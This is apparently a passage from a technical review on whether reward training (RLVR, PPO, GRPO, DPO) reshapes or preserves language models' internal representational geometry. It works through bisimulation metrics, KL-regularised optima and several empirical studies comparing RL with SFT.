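The proof computes values in rounds too, starting from $V_0=0$ and repeatedly setting $V_{n+1}(s)=\max_a\big(r_s^a+\gamma\sum_u P_{su}^a V_n(u)\big)$. Suppose the bound holds after $n$ rounds. Switching from $s$ to $s'$ changes an action's immediate reward by $|r_s^a-r_{s'}^a|$. It also changes the expected value of the next state by at most $W_{d_n}(P_s^a,P_{s'}^a)$, because moving a unit of probability from $u$ to $v$ changes that value by at most $d_n(u,v)$. Adding the reward change to the discounted value change gives the formula for $d_{n+1}$, and taking the best action in each state can't widen the gap. The bound holds at the start, when everything is zero, so it holds in every round and in the limit.

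States with equal value can still be far apart under bisimulation, because the distance depends on how they earn reward as well as how much. If state C gives a reward of 0.72 immediately and then leads to the dead end, it has the same value as A, but the distance between them is $0.72+0.9\times0.8=1.44$.

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The reward usually arrives once, at the end, without a discount. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) extends the metric and its value bounds to this undiscounted case. Suppose a checker marks one-token answers to sums. The prompts "3 + 4" and "5 + 2" are at distance 0, because any given token earns the same reward after either prompt. "3 + 4" and "3 + 5" are at distance 1, the maximum, because "7" is right for one and wrong for the other. The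 metric groups prompts by their correct answers, even if the model answers them all equally well.

Another version gives a different grouping because it averages over the actions a particular policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) takes, instead of using the action with the largest gap. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) shows that the resulting distance bounds differences in value under that policy. By this measure, the distance between two sums is the difference between the model's success rates on them. So before an answer is complete, "geometry that follows reward" could mean grouping by correct answer or by chance of success. A regression on finished answers avoids this ambiguity because each answer has a known reward.

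The value bound makes bisimulation a sensible geometry for a network to have, but it doesn't show that gradient descent will produce it.

### What agents learn from reward

Halvagal and colleagues used their maze task to compare the geometries that two learning methods produce. They trained two networks from random weights, with the same architecture except at the outputs. One used DQN (deep Q-network), which learns to predict the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. The other used PPO, which adjusts the action probabilities directly. Both networks solved the maze.

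Halvagal and colleagues then tested whether each network grouped locations by best move or by symmetry. In a simple grid, two squares may be mirror images, so that the agent should go up from one and right from the other. Bisimulation doesn't match such pairs because it compares the same action in both states. The researchers therefore used a broader equivalence, the MDP homomorphism, which allows the actions to be relabelled.

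The DQN network represented symmetric locations similarly but not locations that share a best move, while the PPO network did the opposite. Symmetry can't explain the PPO result, because few pairs of locations that share a best move are also symmetric. DQN also learns from stored past experience, whereas PPO learns only from its current behaviour, so the researchers trained a third network with SARSA, which predicts values like DQN but collects data like PPO. Its representations resembled DQN's, which suggests that the learning objective caused the difference.

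In this maze, symmetric locations have the same value, so DQN's geometry is consistent with a network that represents expected reward. PPO's geometry isn't, even though the same network had a second output trained to predict value. Language-model developers mostly use PPO and GRPO, which both adjust action probabilities directly, and GRPO doesn't predict value. If the maze result carries over, reward training would group a language model's representations by the next token to write rather than by expected reward.

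The pattern was less clear in other tasks. On Cartpole, where an agent balances a pole, both methods grouped states by action, but only DQN also grouped mirror images. In the video game Pong, DQN grouped mirror images only slightly, and PPO grouped states by action only in its last layers.

Halvagal and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct a small version of the maze, described in text. The model's hidden states grouped locations by best move under all six descriptions, but clearly grouped them by symmetry only when the description was a drawn tree. The researchers suggest that tuning with PPO or GRPO may shift language models towards grouping by action, but they didn't compare a model before and after tuning.

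*Hidden States as Value Gradients* (Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven, 2026) looks for a more specific structure, the value gradient. This vector shows how fast the value changes as each physical variable changes, and in optimal control the best action depends on it. The agents in the paper observe only part of the physical systems they control, so they use recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from one time step to the next. The paper proves that some recurrent networks can hold the value gradient in their hidden state, up to a linear map, and then tests whether training makes them do so.

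The test used a two-variable model of a firing neuron, which the agent had to bring to rest. The researchers computed 500 optimal trajectories with their true value gradients, and trained six types of recurrent network with PPO, ten times each. They then fitted a linear map from hidden state to value gradient and measured how much of the gradient's variance it explained on trajectories left out of the fit. The control, a linear map from the true physical state, already explains 87% of the variance, so a network that only tracked that state would score about the same without representing anything further about value.

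With reward alone, the six types scored between 73% and 91%, and only one clearly beat its baseline. The researchers then added a loss that pushed the hidden state towards the value gradient estimated by the critic, the network that predicts value during PPO training. Scores rose to between 87% and 95%, and five of the six types beat their baselines. The structure therefore came mainly from a training signal applied directly to the hidden states. Standard RLHF and RLVR have no such signal. Even a high score shows only that the gradient can be read from the hidden state. A network could store the gradient in a direction with so little variance that it hardly affects distances.

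### What the KL penalty fixes

Under a KL penalty, the ideal policy is the reference model reweighted by reward. To see why, fix a prompt and write the objective as a single sum over answers:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator on the right doesn't sum to 1 over all answers, so divide it by its total, $Z=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, and call the result $\pi^*$. The objective becomes

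$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Training can't change the first term. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. For any two answers, the log of their probability ratio rises by the difference in their rewards divided by $\beta$.

A small example shows how little this constrains hidden states. The softmax function turns a model's token scores into probabilities, so with only two possible answers, A and B, the log-odds of A are $u\cdot h$, where $h$ is the last hidden state and $u$ is A's row of the output matrix minus B's. Suppose A is right for prompt 1 and B for prompt 2. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the reference model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, and $\beta=0.5$. At the optimum, the log-odds of A are $+2$ on prompt 1 and $-2$ on prompt 2, which gives the right answer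 a probability of 0.88 each time. All four tuned models below have these log-odds.

| Model | Output vector $u$ | Hidden states for prompts 1 and 2 | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | (2, 0) | (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 2 |
| Tuned, output vector changed | (2, 2) | (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 2 |
| Tuned, hidden states changed | (2, 0) | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | 2.8 |
| Tuned, hidden states spread out | (2, 0) | (1, 10) and (−1, −10) | 20.1 |
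| Tuned, hidden states drawn together | (20, 0) | (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0) | 0.2 |

The reference model's second coordinate already distinguishes the prompts, but its output vector gives that coordinate zero weight. Tuning can either change the output vector to use the second coordinate or copy the distinction into the coordinate the output vector already uses. The distance between the prompts' representations can grow or shrink tenfold without changing the model's answers.

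A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, which constrains the last hidden state much more tightly than a small one would. But *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves, for the class of models it studies, that two models can have nearly identical output distributions and still have very different representations. We therefore can't tell from the optimal output distribution alone whether reward training preserves the geometry. An argument that it does has to consider the path that training takes from the base model.

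### Why training might stay close to the base model

*RL's Razor* argues that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the base model even without a KL penalty, because it is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from answers it has just written itself. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and the base model has probabilities $p(y)$. Let $p_{\mathrm{right}}$ be the base model's distribution restricted to right answers and rescaled to sum to 1. For any policy $q$ that gives only right answers,

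$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{right}})-\log p(\text{right}).$$

The last term is the same for every such $q$, so $p_{\mathrm{right}}$ is the perfect policy closest to the base model. The reweighting formula also gives $p_{\mathrm{right}}$ as $\beta$ approaches 0.

Suppose the base model gives two right answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and wrong answers the other 0.6. The closest policy that is always right gives the two answers probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, at a KL divergence of 0.92 from the base model. SFT on examples that contain only the rarer right answer would also make the model always right, but at a divergence of 2.30. On-policy training tends towards the closer policy because the model mostly samples, and so mostly reinforces, the right answers that were already more likely.

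The paper proves that policy-gradient training converges to the perfect policy closest to the base model, but the proof assumes that the available policies form a convex set, and a transformer's policies don't. Its experiments are better evidence for language models. They compared two on-policy methods with two that learn from fixed data, using science questions. One method in each pair also learned from wrong answers. At the same accuracy, both on-policy methods had a smaller KL divergence from the base model than the fixed-data methods, so learning from wrong answers doesn't explain the difference.

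All of this concerns a model's outputs, which can evidently stay close to the base model's without its hidden states staying equally close. In the paper's small digit-classification experiment, KL divergence from the base model explained 96% of the variance in how much a network forgot an earlier task, whereas the size of the change in its activations explained 52% to 55%. If activations moved in step with KL divergence, both should have predicted forgetting about equally well.

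*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from outputs to weights. It proves that if one small training step changes the model's output distribution by at most $K$ in KL divergence, the weights move by at most about $\sqrt{2K/\mu}$, where $\mu$ measures how sensitive the output is to the weights along that step. The bound is loose when $\mu$ is small, and it covers only one of the hundreds or thousands of steps in a run.

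In the RLVR models that Zhu and colleagues examined, the principal directions of the weight matrices (those a matrix stretches most) barely rotated and the amount of stretching hardly changed, while SFT altered both much more. They also compared SFT and RLVR versions of Qwen3-14B-Base with similar mathematics scores, so the contrast doesn't depend only on SFT models that had learned more. RLVR changed the weights that contribute most to the principal directions less often than chance would predict. When they froze the large principal weights and trained the remaining 70% or so, the run closely followed full training. Training only the principal half of the weights worked worst.

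RLVR appears to change fewer weights than SFT partly because of rounding. Between 36% and 92% of weights were unchanged after RLVR, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. These models store weights in bfloat16, a number format with few significant digits, so rounding erases many small updates. *RL's Razor* repeated its training in a more precise format and reached the same performance with almost no unchanged weights.

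Zhu and colleagues attribute the location of the updates to the structure of the pretrained weights. To test this, they rotated the weights in two layers of a Qwen3-4B model without changing its outputs, then trained it again. In those layers, the updated weights overlapped with those from the original run no more than expected by chance, while the overlap stayed high in the other layers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because rotating a matrix also rotates any update to it, so two runs could make the same functional change and still alter different individual weights.

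Their explanation also relies on training being on-policy, but they found the same pattern in models tuned with DPO and the related method SimPO, which both learn from fixed pairs of answers. Something else, perhaps the small size of the updates, must account for at least part of the pattern.

Stable principal directions in the weights don't rule out reward-aligned geometry either. In the worked example with topic and quality axes, tripling the smaller axis multiplied the reward coefficient by nine but barely changed CKA. An update that avoids a matrix's strongest directions could amplify a weak reward direction in the same way.

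### The lazy regime

If the weights move very little, a network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights. For weights $\theta$ that start at $\theta_0$,

$$f_\theta(x)\approx f_{\theta_0}(x)+\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

In what theorists call the lazy regime, training changes a network's outputs but barely changes its features. Training then depends on the neural tangent kernel (NTK), the inner product $\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$, which measures how much an update on input $x'$ changes the output on $x$. The kernel stays nearly constant, so inputs that are similar under it at the start of training remain similar. The theory began with extremely wide networks, where slight changes to each unit can add up to a large change in the output. In the contrasting "rich" regime, the features change to suit the task.

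*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether RLVR is lazy by replacing tuned models with their linear approximations. The KL divergence between the real model and its approximation was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four RLVR models, but 12.7 and 17.9 for two SFT models. The kernel and the main directions of the activations also changed less under reinforcement learning than under SFT.

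The SFT comparison isn't well controlled, because a linear approximation will fail for any model that has changed enough, and the study didn't match SFT and RLVR for how much the outputs had changed. The small RLVR figures are informative without that comparison, but they don't show that the hidden states stayed the same. Under the approximation, every hidden state can change in proportion to the change in the weights, and those changes could all lie along a reward direction.

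Longer training can also push a model out of the lazy regime. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard mathematics problems for 2,048 steps instead of 512, the linear approximation began to break down. The model solved more problems that the base model could not, but it could no longer solve some easier ones.

Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, splits the kernel into two parts, and the result complicates the case for preservation. Let $\phi(c)$ be the last hidden state for context $c$ (the prompt and the tokens so far), $J(c)$ its derivative with respect to the weights that produce it, and $W$ the output matrix. Then

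$$K(c,c')=\langle\phi(c),\phi(c')\rangle\,I+W J(c)J(c')^\top W^\top.$$

The inner-product term gives the effect of changing the output matrix while the hidden states stay fixed, and the other term gives that of changing the hidden states.

Tomihari found that hidden states from different samples point in similar directions, with a mean cosine of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. When the inner products between hidden states are positive, rewarding a token in one context also makes the output matrix favour that token in every other context. Training through the output matrix alone therefore makes the model more confident but gives it little ability to tell contexts apart, which has to come from changes in its hidden states.

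In the toy model, an output vector can solve the task alone by starting to use an unused coordinate, but real hidden states, at least in Pythia, seem to need some rearranging. Training only Pythia's output matrix with GRPO raised the reward very little, and most of the gain came after the other weights were free to change. In ordinary training, the output matrix completed more of its eventual change early on than the other layers did. But Tomihari scaled each part of the network by its own total change, so this doesn't show that the hidden states changed less.

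### Predictions for new and pretrained networks

| Starting point | If reward reshapes the geometry | If training preserves it |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Representations come to group states by value or by best action, depending on the algorithm | Features stay close to random, and the network learns by recombining them |
| Pretrained weights | Distances follow reward, or the next token, more closely than in the base model | Distances stay close to the base model's, and closer than after SFT to the same performance |

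The maze experiments suggest that reward training reshapes geometry in networks trained from scratch. A randomly initialized network has no useful arrangement to preserve, and only the reward indicates which differences between inputs matter. The theory of the lazy regime began with random networks, so networks trained from scratch can also learn in that regime, but the maze networks did not. Their representations changed substantially, and the grouping typical of each algorithm appeared before performance peaked.

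For pretrained models, the arguments for reshaping and for preservation can both hold. The arguments for preservation suggest that the model moves only a limited distance, while bisimulation and the maze results concern the direction of movement, so a small change mostly along a reward direction would fit both. The arguments for preservation are predictably weaker under conditions such as long training, hard problems and tasks that the base model's features fit poorly. They are also weaker for preference tuning on answers written by other models, because the on-policy argument doesn't cover it.

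Nguyen and colleagues used GRPO to train small networks to recognize handwritten digits, some starting from random weights and others after pretraining on data in which certain digits were rare. The more uneven the pretraining data, the fewer weights changed during reward training and the longer the network took to learn the rare digits. The pretrained networks also became less likely to find the right answer within several attempts, but the randomly initialized ones did not. The study didn't compare how far the hidden states moved from the two starting points, or whether they moved towards the reward.

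## How far does geometry move under RL with verifiable rewards?

Researchers nearly always find that RLVR changes a language model's representations less than SFT does, and several conclude that reinforcement learning preserves the geometry while SFT rewrites it. RLVR does seem to leave the overall arrangement largely intact, but some RLVR models look much more different from their starting models when researchers examine neighbours, single directions or text like that used in training. The contrast with SFT is also hard to attribute to the reward, because most comparisons involve different starting models or training texts.

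### Similarity to the starting model

In the most direct comparison, *RL's Razor* trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same prompts with either GRPO or SFT. GRPO used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. The paper then compared the original and tuned models' representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs using CKNNA, the version of CKA restricted to near neighbours. Among models with similar accuracy on the new task, similarity to the original model was 0.94 after GRPO and 0.56 after SFT.

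The measure behind the 0.94 is more lenient than it looks, because the paper's version of the formula leaves out pairs of paragraphs that were neighbours before tuning but not after. The result also depends on the number of neighbours and paragraphs, which the paper doesn't report. But SFT scored only 0.56 on the same formula, so it must have changed the inner products even among paragraphs that remained neighbours.

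Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) report even higher similarity in *PRISM*. They studied mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which a model keeps learning to predict text. Their mid-training used about 27 billion tokens of high-quality material rich in mathematics, code and science. They then applied reinforcement learning, and CKA between the models before and after it stayed above 0.998 for three models and three sets of inputs. Reinforcement learning changed about 5% of the weights, whereas mid-training changed more than 90%.

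Mid-training changed nearly all the weights in every model, but its effect on the representations varied from model to model, so the share of weights that change does not reliably indicate how far the geometry moves. Reinforcement learning can also improve performance substantially even when CKA is high. When mid-training had included science data, reinforcement learning raised scores on GPQA-Diamond, a test of expert-level science, by 17 to 28 points.

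A model's geometry may have changed substantially even when CKA is 0.998. In the earlier example with a topic axis and a much smaller quality axis, tuning could stretch the quality axis by a factor of 2.7, making the reward coefficient about seven times as large, before CKA fell below 0.998. If the two axes had started with equal variance, stretching the quality axis by about 7% would have lowered CKA to 0.998. The result from Runwal and colleagues therefore rules out large changes along a model's dominant directions, but a weak reward direction could have grown a great deal.

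### Different neighbours in a similar arrangement

Chan and colleagues measured both the overall arrangement and the neighbours. For RLVR, they mainly compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with a model trained from it with an unusually long run of reinforcement learning, which they call ProRL. For SFT, they compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which learned from reasoning written by a larger model. The inputs were step-by-step solutions to competition mathematics problems, and each token was a separate point.

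CKA remained high after RLVR and dropped after SFT. Neighbour overlap, averaged over layers, was much lower than 1 in both cases:

| Training | $k=5$ | $k=10$ | $k=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR (ProRL) | 0.455 | 0.484 | 0.577 |
| SFT | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.132 |

These scores divide the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours across the two sets, so 0.484 at $k=10$ means that about 65% of a token's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same after RLVR, and 0.068 means that about 13% did after SFT. RLVR therefore replaced roughly a third of these neighbours but left the overall arrangement similar.

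Chan and colleagues suggest that RLVR brings related reasoning steps closer together, but the overlap score doesn't measure what the new neighbours have in common.

Small movements could also produce the result. Suppose a token's ten nearest neighbours lie at distances from 1.000 to 1.009, and the next ten at distances from 1.010 to 1.019. If tuning lengthens the first ten distances by 1% and shortens the next ten by 1%, all ten neighbours change and the overlap falls from 1 to 0, but CKA would barely change. A constant shift could also be the cause, because it can change neighbours chosen by cosine similarity, as in the worked example, without affecting CKA. Recomputing the neighbours after centering both models' representations would test this.

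The 0.484 should be compared with the overlap expected from training that has nothing to do with reward. Chance is too low a baseline, because a tuned model keeps most of the structure it started with, and almost any modest change to its weights would leave the overlap well above chance. If the solutions supplied 100,000 tokens, two unrelated models would share only about one neighbour in 10,000 at $k=10$, and even the SFT model's overlap is far above that.

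A better baseline would be a copy of the starting model whose outputs had changed by the same amount for some other reason. One could add random noise to its weights until its KL divergence from the original matched that of the RLVR model, or repeat the training with the rewards shuffled among the answers. If the overlap were again near 0.48, the loss of neighbours would not be evidence of an effect specific to reward. One could also repeat the real training with another random seed. If the two runs acquired many of the same new neighbours, the change would be systematic, but it could still be a response to the training text rather than to the reward.

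Chan and colleagues also call the change in neighbours irreversible. They turned both models in each pair into embedding models, which represent a whole text as one vector, by training them in the same way to place related texts close together. CKA between the paired models rose, but the neighbour overlap between ProRL and its starting model fell slightly, from 0.484 to 0.474.

Two embedding models trained separately from the same starting point would probably disagree about some neighbours anyway. The benchmarks used three training seeds, so comparing those seeds could show how much disagreement is normal. Without that comparison, an overlap of 0.474 doesn't show that the original change persisted.

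Any changes to the neighbours had little effect on how useful the embeddings were. On a broad multilingual benchmark, the four RLVR-based embedding models scored within 0.2 points of those built from their starting models, while an SFT-based model lost 12 points. But the SFT-based model gained 0.99 points on code and 0.65 on searches that require reasoning, so SFT didn't damage its representations for every purpose.

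### Directions and spectra

Nguyen and colleagues measured the angles between the main directions of variation in the activations before and after tuning. They also measured spectrum drift, which compares the amount of variation along each main direction without asking where the directions point:

$$\frac{\|\sigma(X)-\sigma(Y)\|_2}{\|\sigma(X)\|_2},$$

where $\sigma(X)$ lists the singular values of the centered activations. Across the models they examined, reinforcement learning produced consistently small angles and much less spectrum drift than SFT.

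The two measures detect different changes. When tuning triples the spread along the quality axis in the worked example, the top direction doesn't turn, but the singular values go from 20 and 2 to 20 and 6. Spectrum drift is therefore 0.20, while CKA falls by only 0.003. But if tuning shrank topic to ±1 and stretched quality to ±10, the singular values would still be 20 and 2. Spectrum drift would be 0 even though CKA had fallen to 0.02 and every answer had a new nearest neighbour. Low spectrum drift and small angles together are better evidence of stability than either alone, but both could miss the growth of a very weak direction.

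The same study compared neural tangent kernels before and after tuning, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 256 samples to calculate the relative change in each kernel entry. The changes clustered tightly around zero after reinforcement learning and spread much more widely after SFT. This is indirect evidence about representational geometry, because the kernel depends on gradients as well as hidden states.

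*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tracks the spectrum throughout training in two families of open models, OLMo and Pythia. One measure is effective rank, roughly the number of directions that share the variation, which is calculated by scaling the spectrum to sum to 1 and taking the exponential of its entropy. The other is how quickly the variation falls off from the strongest direction to the weakest.

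During pretraining, the number of directions in use fell sharply and later rose. Li and colleagues call the rise "entropy-seeking", and it coincided with a peak in the memorization of short word sequences. They found that SFT and DPO both increase the number again. Performance improved on text like the training data, but models became less robust on other text.

This suggests that SFT "rewrites" by spreading variation over more directions. But a higher effective rank could come from either memorized detail or reward structure. In the worked example, tripling the quality axis raises the effective rank from 1.06 to 1.33, calculated from variances.

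Researchers can also track directions that represent known concepts. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained four instruction-tuned models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics or programming. For each of seven concepts, such as refusal, sycophancy and power-seeking, they collected two contrasting groups of examples and measured the distance between the groups' average hidden states. They then divided the distance after tuning by the distance before it, so a ratio below 1 means that tuning drew the groups together.

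SFT reduced the separation for several concepts, notably refusal and power-seeking, but had less effect on stereotyping and coordination with other AI systems. RLVR left the separations largely unchanged. The models' behaviour followed a similar pattern, with SFT changing scores by an average of 4.96 percentage points and RLVR by 1.53 across measures that included these concepts, truthfulness and toxicity.

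For each concept, the change in separation also correlated with the change in behaviour, with absolute correlations between 0.57 and 0.95. Those figures probably make the relationship look more precise than it is, because the data include multiple checkpoints tuned from the same models. If SFT changes both behaviour and separation more than RLVR does, pooling the methods could also produce a correlation even if the two changes are not closely linked within either method.

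The direction from one group of hidden states to another can change even if the distance between them stays the same. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, looked for such a change between Qwen3-0.6B and a public version of it trained with GRPO on grade-school mathematics. The inputs were 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of roughly similar length. At each layer, Nabi computed the vector from the average hidden state for the factual questions to the average for the mathematics problems, and compared its direction in the two models.

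The cosine between the old and new directions averaged 0.453 across the 28 layers, with a minimum of 0.17 near the middle of the network. Two random directions in a space of this size would usually have a cosine within about 0.06 of zero, so part of the original direction remained. The hidden states of individual prompts also moved, and their average cosine with the original states was 0.987 in the first layer and 0.489 in the last.

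A classifier retrained on the new hidden states still separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly. That isn't strong evidence that the model preserved a distinction between reasoning and recall, because a classifier using only the words in the prompts did almost as well.

This result can be compatible with CKA scores near 1. If training rotated the whole space, every cosine with the original directions could fall while all the distances stayed the same. Nabi didn't calculate CKA or compare the result with how far unrelated directions turned, so the change could be a general rotation or specific to reasoning. The checkpoint also came from someone else's training run, whose learning rate, number of steps and KL penalty might explain the size of the change, and there was no SFT model for comparison.

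### Were the SFT comparisons fair?

To show that the training method caused a difference in geometry, a study should apply both methods to the same starting model, with comparable training. Only two of these studies come close to meeting these conditions.

| Study | Same starting model for SFT and RL | Training text | What the study matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RL's Razor* | Yes | Same prompts, but SFT answers came from other models | Final accuracy |
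| Elcock and colleagues | Yes | Nearly the same problems, but SFT imitated reference solutions | Amount of training data |
| Nguyen and colleagues (linear approximations) | For one of two SFT models | Different datasets | Neither |
| Chan and colleagues (neighbour overlap) | No | Different datasets | Neither |

In the comparison by Chan and colleagues, RLVR started from the model that SFT had produced. SFT had to turn a mathematics model into one that writes long chains of reasoning, while ProRL refined a model that already wrote them. The inputs were also long chains of reasoning, so we would expect SFT to have changed their representations more than ProRL did. Two of the RLVR models that Nguyen and colleagues approximated also started from this SFT model.

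Elcock and colleagues avoided that problem, but their training settings allowed SFT to change the weights more than RLVR could. On mathematics, SFT ran for 351 steps with a peak learning rate four times as high as that of RLVR, which ran for 150 steps. Their optimizer, AdamW, usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. After accounting for the decay in SFT's learning rate, SFT could have moved each weight nearly five times as far as RLVR on mathematics and about twice as far on programming. RLVR also had a small KL penalty, which plain SFT lacked.

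The amount of text doesn't explain the difference, at least on mathematics. GRPO sampled 16 answers to each problem, so it learned from about 307,000 answers. SFT processed about 22,000 examples, counting repeats, and still changed the models more.

The source of the training text matters more. In *RL's Razor*, RL used answers the model had written itself, while SFT used answers from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for science. When SFT instead used outputs from a model already trained with RL, the new model matched RL's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting old ones. SFT can therefore be as conservative as RL if it is trained on suitable text.

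That experiment measured behaviour, so we don't know whether the CKNNA score would also have risen from 0.56 to about 0.94. If it had, the source of the text would explain the difference in geometry better than the use of a reward. Elcock and colleagues found some related evidence in SFT with an added KL penalty. As they strengthened the penalty, the separations between concepts moved back towards their original size. For refusal in one model, the ratio rose from 0.87 to 0.92.

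Comparing models at equal accuracy isn't a complete control either. Reinforcement learning usually changes a model's outputs less than SFT does at the same accuracy, so its smaller effect on geometry may result from that smaller change in outputs. A stricter test would compare SFT and RLVR models matched on both accuracy and KL divergence from the starting model.

### What the choice of text can hide

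The Wikipedia paragraphs in *RL's Razor* were unrelated to the training tasks. This suited the paper's aim of testing whether the model had retained its general representations, but it could have missed a change confined to those tasks. The concepts in the study by Elcock and colleagues have a similar limitation, since there is no obvious reason why training on mathematics would change how a model represents refusal.

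Chan and colleagues tested the same models on mathematical reasoning text and on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions on many subjects. For each, they found the rotation that best aligns the tuned model with its starting model and scored how close it came to a one-to-one matching of units. A score of 1 means the matching is exact, and 0 means the rotation spreads each unit evenly over all the others.

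| Tuned model | Training | Mathematical reasoning | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo 0.5B | RLVR | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo 1.5B | RLVR | 0.948 | 0.996 |
| Qwen3-4B-PSR | RLVR | 0.812 | 0.984 |
| Polaris-7B | RLVR | 0.658 | 0.962 |
| Qwen2.5-7B tuned with PPO | RL on chat data | 0.634 | 0.992 |
| Polaris-4B | RLVR | 0.437 | 0.971 |
| ProRL 1.5B | RLVR | 0.161 | 0.834 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT | 0.108 | 0.223 |

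Every model was less similar to its starting model on mathematical reasoning than on the exam questions. On mathematical reasoning, ProRL looks nearly as different from its starting model as the SFT model does. The exam questions alone would have shown almost no change in the units of most models.

Some of the gap may come from the method. If a set of texts produces little variation along some directions, the best rotation of those directions is poorly determined, and small changes can make the units look mixed. A pure rotation would also lower the score. Even so, the contrast between the two sets of text is a good reason to distrust a finding of stability based only on unrelated inputs. Runwal and colleagues found high CKA on all three of their input sets, but rotation does not change CKA.

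Even relevant text can't reveal a reward effect if every example would earn the same reward. Chan and colleagues built their mathematics set from solutions written by another model, Qwen3-32B, and discarded those that an automated judge marked wrong, which left 32 of 57 solutions at the hardest level. A set containing only right answers can't show whether a model has learned to separate right from wrong reasoning. Testing that would require right and wrong solutions to the same problems, preferably of similar length and style.

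### Longer training

ProRL had the lowest unit-correspondence score of the RLVR models on both sets of text, which Chan and colleagues attribute to prolonged training. On mathematical reasoning it scored 0.161, much closer to the SFT model's 0.108 than to the two SimpleRL-Zoo models' scores, which were above 0.9. This doesn't fit a passage in which they describe ProRL's best-fitting rotation as nearly a one-to-one matching of units.

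The neighbour overlap of 0.484 also comes from ProRL, so it may exaggerate what a shorter run would do.

The linear approximation broke down in the longer run by Nguyen and colleagues, which is also consistent with an effect of duration. But that run used only hard problems, and their difficulty may matter as much as the run's length, because training on easy problems puts less pressure on the model to develop new features.

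In the runs studied by Runwal and colleagues, by contrast, most of the weight changes took place in the first 200 to 400 steps, while one model family's performance was still improving after hundreds of steps. Further training can apparently keep raising the reward after weight changes have slowed.

ProRL differs from the other RLVR models in its starting model and training recipe as well as its duration. Comparing how checkpoints from a single long run represent the same texts would show whether the geometry keeps moving or settles early.

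## How far does geometry move under preference tuning?

In an early case study, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO, a preference-tuning method, to make GPT-2 medium and Llama-2-7B less toxic. They found that the parts of the models that promoted toxic words were still there afterwards. Researchers have since disagreed about how far DPO moves a model's geometry. In some experiments the geometry stays close to the base model's or shifts by nearly the same vector for every prompt, while in another the geometry of the final layers changes drastically. There is very little comparable evidence on RLHF with PPO.

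### Toxic vectors that DPO left in place

Each layer of a language model contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of several thousand units. Each unit has a key vector and a value vector, and the better the hidden state matches the key, the more of the value vector the unit adds to the hidden state. Some value vectors make toxic words more likely. To find them, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognize toxic comments and picked the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. Subtracting a scaled copy of one of these from GPT-2's last hidden state lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

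DPO lowered the score to 0.208 while barely changing any individual weight. The toxic value vectors remained, but the model activated them less. In GPT-2, the hidden states had shifted away from the matching keys, and this shift was the sum of tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of those vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the shift, but their units were inactive on these prompts, and an inactive unit in GPT-2 has a slightly negative activation, which reverses the vector it adds. Llama 2 didn't show this pattern. It has gates that scale each unit's activation, and after DPO they reduced the activation of the toxic units. Because the toxic vectors were intact, the researchers could make both models more toxic again by reactivating them.

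A plot of GPT-2's hidden states at one layer shows them moving in roughly the same direction across prompts, which resembles a constant shift, but the shift need not stay constant in later layers. On a toxic prompt, the shift switches off units that would have added toxic value vectors. A harmless prompt has few such units to switch off, so the two prompts' hidden states can move by different amounts, which changes the distance between them.

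The training data may also have favoured a simple change. The researchers produced the toxic answers by steering GPT-2 with the same toxicity probe, and the preferred answers were GPT-2's most likely continuations. The pairs therefore differed mainly in toxicity, and GPT-2 could already write the preferred answers. Preferences about helpfulness or honesty might require more varied changes.

### Charts for repetition and sycophancy

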